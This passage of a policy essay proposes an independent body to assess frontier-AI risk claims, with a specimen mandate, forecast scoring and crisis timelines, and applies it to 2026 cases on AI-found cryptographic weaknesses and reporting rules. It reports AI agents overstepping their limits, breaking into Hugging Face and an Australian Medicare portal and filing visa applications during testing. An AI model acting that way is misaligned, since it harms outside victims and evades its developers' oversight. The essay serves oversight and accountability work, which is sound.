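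Testing members on forecasts would take less work. Every quarter, they could predict, for example, whether any developer will report a containment failure, and their predictions could be checked against an incident registry. Cooke's method scores ranges for quantities, so yes-or-no forecasts need a different measure. The simplest is the Brier score, for which lower is better. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

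Suppose seven out of ten events happen. A forecaster who gave each event a 70% chance scores 0.21, one who gave each 50% scores 0.25, and one who gave each 95% scores 0.27, the worst of the three. The organisers should compare the body's forecasts with a simple rule, such as assuming that events will be as common as they were last year. If the body's short-term forecasts are no more accurate than that rule, they add nothing.

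The body should also publish a yearly list of its errors, with the cause of each and what it has changed. Members will hide errors if every admission counts against them, so an error they report promptly should count less than one someone else discovers.

### When it should lose the role

Founders should remove a body only for a pattern of failure or a breach of trust, since even a good assessor will have some misses and false alarms. Failing the exercises, or doing worse than the simple forecasting rule for two years in a row, should trigger a review with six months to improve. Hiding a result, or changing a finding at the request of a government, developer or donor, should end the designation immediately. If only one member was responsible and the others reported it, removing that member is enough.

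A body can also lose the ability to assess some models through no fault of its own. If a developer or foreign government cuts off its access for more than three months, the body should have to announce which models it can no longer assess. The governments that designated it can then restore the access or give that part of the role to someone else.

Governments could silence an assessor by removing it, so removal should require a two-thirds majority, and the governments should have to publish their evidence for one of the grounds in the mandate. They should not be able to remove the body for poor performance while it is handling an urgent claim. A named deputy, perhaps one of the bodies with the right to challenge its findings, should be ready to take over the same day. The designation should expire after five years unless the governments renew it, since the best choice in 2027 may not be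 the best in 2032.

### A specimen mandate

The numbers below are starting points for negotiation.

1. The Board estimates how likely and how severe harms from frontier AI are. It does not decide what anyone should do about them.
2. It judges whether a specified event has happened or will happen by a stated date, whether a model has a defined capability, and how likely a described scenario is over the coming years. It may estimate how far a precaution would lower a risk.
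3. Any participating government, parliament or developer, or any three members, may request an assessment. Anyone else may submit a claim in confidence, and staff will reply.
4. Science academies nominate twelve members for single four-year terms. Governments may reject nominees but not replace them with their own.
5. Voting members hold no job, contract or shares with a developer. They abstain on a former employer's models for two years. Each finding needs three voters with practical experience of the subject.
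6. Developers provide models, including internal ones, and also logs, training records and private interviews with staff. They do so within 24 hours for urgent claims and 14 days for others.
7. A levy that the treasury collects funds the Board through five-year grants, with a reserve for emergencies.
8. For slow assessments, members record private estimates before they meet. Outside experts then have 30 days to review the draft. The Board publishes its report on a fixed date each year, with every estimate, any dissent and the evidence that would change its conclusions.
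9. For urgent claims, three members on duty publish a first statement within 24 hours. It gives a probability range, the state of the evidence and the time of the next update. The full Board confirms, changes or withdraws the statement within seven days.
10. The Board publishes without anyone's permission. Developers may correct facts, within six hours for urgent claims and 14 days for others. A judge may withhold technical details for up to 90 days, but never the conclusion or the probability.
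11. An outside team tests the Board with 20 hidden dangers and 20 harmless models every two years. The Board publishes the results, its forecast scores and its errors.
12. The designation ends after five years unless governments renew it. Two-thirds of them may end it earlier if the Board fails its tests and does not improve within six months, or if it hides or alters a finding under pressure. They publish their reasons, and a named deputy takes over the same day.

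## Issuing an assessment during a crisis

Under a mandate like this one, three members on duty have 24 hours to publish a first statement about an urgent claim. They may have to do so on a Sunday, with incomplete evidence and a minister pressing for an answer, so the body should decide the order of work in advance and practise it.

### From the alarm to the first statement

The time limits below run from the moment the claim arrives. They are starting points, and a practice alarm will show which ones are too tight.

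| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Receive the claim and tell the sender who is handling it | 1 hour |
| Check that it is specific enough to judge | 3 hours |
| Secure the evidence | 4 hours for an order to preserve it, 24 hours for copies |
| Convene the three members on duty | 6 hours |
| State a probability and a level of confidence | 16 hours |
| Record dissent and send the draft to the developer | 18 hours |
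| Publish | 24 hours |
| Update | At the time given in the last statement, and daily in the first week |
| Renew or withdraw the warning | On a date given in the warning, at most 14 days ahead |

A duty officer can write down the claim and reply to the sender within an hour. If somebody may be in danger, the officer should also call the possible victim at once and explain that nobody has checked the claim. A hospital, for example, can disconnect a computer without waiting for an assessment.

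Staff then have two hours to make the claim checkable. In late November 2026, people on social media were asking whether AI had "cracked" encryption, which is too vague to confirm or refute. "An AI company has a method that recovers a secret key of a named type within a week" is specific enough, because anyone with access to the method could test it. Staff can usually find out whether a checkable version exists by asking the sender a few questions. If none exists, the body should publish what is missing.

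The order to preserve evidence goes out before the members meet because some systems routinely overwrite their logs. It should cover the logs, the exact version of the model and a record of the tools the model had. Copying all this may take a day, but the developer can much sooner send a hash of each file, a short code computed from the file that will no longer match if anyone alters it.

The developer should add random characters to the file before computing the hash. On 29 November the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of the title of an unpublished Anthropic paper without adding any, and somebody had worked out the title by the next morning, according to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. A hash also does not show what the developer deleted beforehand.

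Six hours leaves time for a deputy to step in if a member is asleep or on a plane. Each member writes down a private estimate before the discussion. The statement gives the probability as a range and the confidence separately, for example "5–20%, with low confidence, because we have the victim's logs but not the developer's". A member who disagrees adds their own figure and a one-sentence explanation, and can write the full page later. The members send the draft to the developer at hour 18, which leaves the six hours that the mandate allows for correcting facts. If the developer has not delivered the evidence by hour 24, the members publish anyway and say that the evidence is missing.

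A one-day limit does not suit every danger. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an attack is real, and a real attack will cause a loss of 20 unless someone takes a precaution that costs 1. Acting at once costs 1 whether or not the attack is real. Waiting a day for proof costs nothing if the alarm is false, but if the attack is real, the victim suffers a day's loss and still has to pay for the precaution.

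- If the loss builds up evenly over ten days, waiting costs 0.1 × (2 + 1), or 0.3 on average, so it is better to wait.
- If the loss builds up over two days, waiting costs 0.1 × (10 + 1), or 1.1, so it is better to act at once.

For attacks as fast as the second, the body should privately update the people who can act, hour by hour, and apply the 24-hour limit only to the public statement.

### Updating and withdrawing

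The body should publish each update at the time it announced, even if it has nothing new to report. Daily updates can stop once the full Board has ruled on the first statement, on the seventh day at the latest.

On the last day of a warning's 14-day limit, the members must either renew it with current evidence or withdraw it. They should send any withdrawal to everyone who received the warning. They should also distinguish between a danger that has passed and a warning that was a mistake, because only mistakes belong in the yearly list of errors. The two-week limit gives most logs time to reach the body and keeps a precaution from becoming permanent because nobody reviewed it.

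### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. METR's independent report followed on 26 August.

For at least four days, one company knew about a break-in and another had the logs that would explain it, but nobody had connected the two. A designated body could have published a first statement on 17 July confirming the break-in and saying that its source was unknown. It could also have ordered every developer that had run cybersecurity tests that week to search its logs within 24 hours. OpenAI might then have found the source by 18 July, two days earlier than it did. This gain is modest and depends on the body guessing from the victim's evidence that an AI company might be responsible.

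Credibility would have improved more. For 37 days after OpenAI traced the attack, the public had no independent account of events inside the company. Officials did comment during this time. For example, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) lists on its website a 5 August statement on incidents that resulted from AI evaluations. But an outside assessor with access to OpenAI's logs could have confirmed or corrected the company's account within a week. A thorough investigation would probably still have taken longer, since the UN panel took ten weeks.

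### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June, OpenAI agents got into an Australian government health website that included a portal for Medicare statistics. The government received a report of this 84 days later, on 10 September. A review by several agencies, under the prime minister's department, made 18 recommendations 61 days after that, on 10 November.

The government called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate, according to Piper Alderman. It accepted all the review's recommendations. One was to consider compulsory reporting, with deadlines, of cyber incidents involving AI agents and of misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that goes against the developer's intentions. Another was to consider changing criminal law for cases of serious misconduct.

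A designated body could not have assessed an event that nobody had reported to it. Even a reporting deadline might not have helped, because such deadlines normally start when the developer learns of an incident. If OpenAI's staff did not notice the access until September, they could have met a 24-hour deadline and the government would still have waited nearly three months.

But the attack on Hugging Face gave an assessor an obvious reason to look for other cases. From 20 July, a body with the powers in the specimen mandate could have asked OpenAI which other outside systems its agents had entered. An answer within 14 days would have arrived by 3 August, more than five weeks before the Australian government heard about its own website. The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic a similar question, but only after its panel met in October.

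The review also involved a conflict of interest. The government owned the website that the agents entered, so its officials had a reason to blame the company more than their own security. They may have been fair, but an assessment from a designated outside body would have been easier to trust.

### What the White House said about cryptography

On 3 December, after officials met companies that had signed the September accord, the White House repeated the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries in cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". AI companies had found two unrelated kinds of weakness, so people could easily apply this assessment to the wrong one.

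On 30 November, Anthropic had published a new theoretical attack on lattice-based cryptography, a family of methods meant to protect data even from future quantum computers. Its unreleased models had found the attack. OpenAI and Anthropic later said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet today. They had reported these to the American government and were keeping their methods secret. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that an American official confirmed the government's warning concerned a different discovery from the one in the published papers.

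Independent cryptographers agreed that the published attack was harmless in practice. Three who had reviewed the paper told NPR that the attack was completely impractical (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 researchers, reached the same conclusion, as did the NCSC. Vadim Lyubashevsky, a member of the group, told ITPro that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would fall well short of what the attack needs (*Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). He works for IBM, which developed the algorithms behind the two standards in question, so he had some reason to defend them, but the papers are public and anyone with the training can check his estimate.

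The group did not claim that the standards were permanently safe. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), the group thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack, and Anthropic became somewhat less confident in the underlying mathematics over the long run.

No such agreement exists on the secret discoveries. Three American agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), issued the original assessment on 2 December. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that they had worked on it with the companies involved and did not identify the affected systems. The companies therefore helped to judge how dangerous their own discoveries were, and outsiders could not see the evidence. The NCSC agreed with the American assessment. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take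 action on AI encryption threat* reports that its chief technology officer called the discovery new and "valid", which suggests that his staff had checked at least part of it.

Cryptographers outside government could only look for clues. CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* reports that several suspected a weakness in P-256, a widely used standard. Nadim Kobeissi, who runs a cryptography consultancy, saw no sign that Google and Mozilla believed anyone could break it in practice. His reading of the companies' behaviour is reasonable, but it is not an independent check of the discovery.

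### What "immediate and widespread" leaves open

A threat that is only immediate or only widespread does not fit the government's phrase "immediate and widespread." A foreign spy agency might be able to use a method tomorrow against a few targets, or the method might endanger every bank, but not until 2029. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, so a weakness that nobody can exploit until 2029 is already a problem for a medical record stolen today.

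"Widespread" depends on what one counts. The NCSC's technology chief said that 70% of British internet traffic already had protection against quantum computers. Certificates prove a website's identity to a browser, and a little more than half of those issued in November contained a P-256 key. Both figures can be right, since encrypting traffic and proving identity are separate tasks.

The companies that made the discoveries are acting as if the risk is serious. OpenAI and Anthropic are moving their own systems to newer encryption by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Under the cost-loss rule, a company that accepts a large cost must think the probable loss is larger. The NCSC still considers its 2031 target for the most important British systems sufficient, though it wants organisations that can move faster to do so. A hospital manager who reads both positions cannot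 tell whether the two companies know more than the NCSC, have more to lose or find the change easier.

A designated body with a few security-cleared cryptographers could have made the assessment more useful without describing the method. Its statement might have read like this, with invented figures:

> Two companies have found a mathematical weakness in encryption that many systems use today. Three of our members have examined the method. We estimate a 1–3% chance that anyone will use it against a bank, hospital or government before July 2027, and a 10–25% chance by the end of 2030. Our confidence is low because others may improve the method. One member puts the 2030 figure at 40%. We will report again on 9 December.

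Sharing the method with three more people who have security clearance would give the public its first assessment by someone with no stake in the companies or the government. The main objection is that each person who learns the method could leak it, but the added risk would be small because officials, staff at two companies and at least one outsider already knew something about the discoveries. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, said he had been briefed and called the matter "a big deal", according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

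### A review group that appeared during the alarm

The Cryptography Incident Review Group came closest to being a designated assessor in this case. Its members, who serve in a personal capacity, offered to advise on how to disclose a break and inform those affected, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). But they launched their website on 29 November, in the middle of the rumours, and promised that a statement would follow. An Anthropic engineer posted a link to it, and by midday his post had more than 1.9 million views. Many readers took the group's existence as a sign that encryption had failed.

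Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, notes the irony that a group meant to give measured advice added to the speculation. People would have had less reason to speculate if the group had existed since the spring and published routine reviews. The Free Press Journal's *'Not An Anthropic Group'* notes that the website also did not explain how the group would select cases or publish its findings, or whether the group had any formal authority.

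The group was able to issue its statement on the evening of 30 November, along with Anthropic's papers, because the company had shared the findings with several members beforehand. A body with the same access and a published procedure could have answered the rumours around 26 November, saying which paper it was reviewing and what the paper did not threaten. This would have prevented about four days of worry about the published attack, but not the worry about the secret one, unless the companies had shared that too.

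### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate his administration's AI policy and recommend how to oversee the technology. A central priority for the force is to decide how companies report incidents and how government and industry respond, according to MeriTalk (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force and has said it is considering compulsory reporting.

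The task force has 120 days to send its recommendations to the president. If the period began on 4 October, it ends on 1 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) instead counts from the adoption of the task force's charter on 15 October, which gives 12 February. At its first official meeting, the task force discussed no new laws or rules, but it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on risks to cybersecurity and biosecurity and on control of AI models.

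Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system that gives the government early warning of hacks, breaches, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. Users find minor jailbreaks all the time, so the system needs a severity threshold, or the important reports will be hard to find. One early case shows why the government wants early warning. Anthropic agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August, but this became public only in October.

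The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Without a defined deadline, a company can argue about what counts as a delay. The recommendations should therefore specify how many hours a company has, when that period starts and who besides the government receives the report.

The reporting system could supply the evidence that a designated assessor needs, but the task force would make a poor assessor. Its leaders are officials who advise the president on what to do, and Clayton has said they do not want to hold companies back. At the meeting on 3 December, members of the task force joined the companies in repeating the reassurance about cryptography. Anyone who doubted that assessment had no reason to trust it more after the same government and companies repeated it.

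### Published plans for AI emergencies

Existing rules on incident reporting differ in what triggers a report and how soon it is due. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
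| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days |

The code is voluntary, though developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason to delay. These deadlines apply to the developer, so an assessor's 24 hours might begin only on the sixth day after the developer discovers a breach. That would be too late for an attack that does its damage in two days. An assessor also needs reports from victims and employees, who have no reason to wait for the developer.

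China's emergency law divides the work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Official guidelines for AI services, updated in September 2025, apply this scheme to ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. Under the guidelines, companies should monitor for emergencies, act on them and then assess their own responses. Fixed severity levels are useful because everyone can prepare for each one. Self-assessment is the weak part, since a company that noticed an emergency late is unlikely to emphasise this in its own review.

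Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require developers to plan safeguards for defined danger levels. A framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, has "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that can stop a model's release. These triggers are meant to prevent an emergency, but they do not specify who tells the public what is happening if one occurs.

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies' safety policies generally have this gap. He proposes a public registry of planned responses to specified scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file plans in advance that name a trigger, an action and the resources they will commit. An independent technical panel with rotating members would write the scenarios, and the registry's staff would look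 for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Organisations could lose a bond if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

Mengesha mainly argues that organisations can disclose what they would do even when they cannot agree on how likely a disaster is. He cites experiments in which people had to pool money to avoid a catastrophe. They contributed much less when they did not know the threshold for catastrophe, even if they preferred to cooperate. Seeing what others have promised could reduce that uncertainty.

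The registry would work well with a designated assessor. A power company could promise to disconnect AI agents from its network if the assessor put the chance of an attack above 2%, and a website might set its threshold at 20%. The assessor would then need to publish only one probability, which would be faster than negotiating a response during the attack. The Chatham House proposal for emergency powers under pre-defined conditions could use the same probabilities.

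Triggers like these would also put pressure on the assessor. A developer that had promised to shut down its agents if the estimate reached 10% would argue hard for 9%. If organisations set many different triggers, no single figure would matter so much to everyone, but a few large developers would still have a lot at stake. This is another reason for members to record their estimates before they hear from the company. Mengesha also acknowledges that companies resist such commitments because they want to stay free to decide.

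### Recognising a failing response

Reassurance goes beyond the evidence when people extend it to things nobody examined. In L'Aquila, an official turned the experts' "unlikely" into "no danger". Anthropic was more careful on 30 November and commented only on its published results. But the company had probably already found the weaknesses in current encryption that the government disclosed two days later. Anyone who had read the company's statement as good news about encryption in general then had reason to feel misled. A warning sign is a reassuring sentence that does not state its subject, the period it covers or what the assessors did not check. "These papers do not affect current systems, and we are not commenting on any other research" would have been safer, although the second half would have started rumours.

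When assessors stay silent while facts are checked, many people without a mandate issue their own statements. In Browning's case, a geophysicist did so in a memo. During the cryptography rumours, the exchange Coinbase published its own reassurance, and Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, announced that the result did not affect Bitcoin. He later asked why Anthropic had left this to "random folks like me", according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). thezvi thinks much of the anger at Anthropic was unfair, because critics wrongly assumed that nothing serious was happening. Kobeissi's complaint and thezvi's defence can both be right, since the company may have needed time to check its findings, but an assessor could have issued a short holding statement without reducing that time.

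Rival official statements can do damage even when they are consistent. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that on 2 December the NSA called the discoveries, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" in one statement and signed another denying an "immediate and widespread threat". A careful reader can reconcile the two, but people will quote the first to argue for acting and the second to argue for waiting. A practical test of whether a government has a common assessment is to ask two ministries for the current probability. If their answers differ and neither refers to the other's evidence, the government has none.

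When nobody withdraws a warning, precautions continue after anyone can explain them. Staff may ignore them, or a company may keep a useful system switched off because no one has the authority to turn it on. Some warnings must last longer than two weeks, since a mathematical weakness in a cryptographic method does not go away. The members should renew these warnings on schedule and tie their end to something measurable. A warning about P-256, for example, could end in the first month in which fewer than 1% of new website certificates use it.
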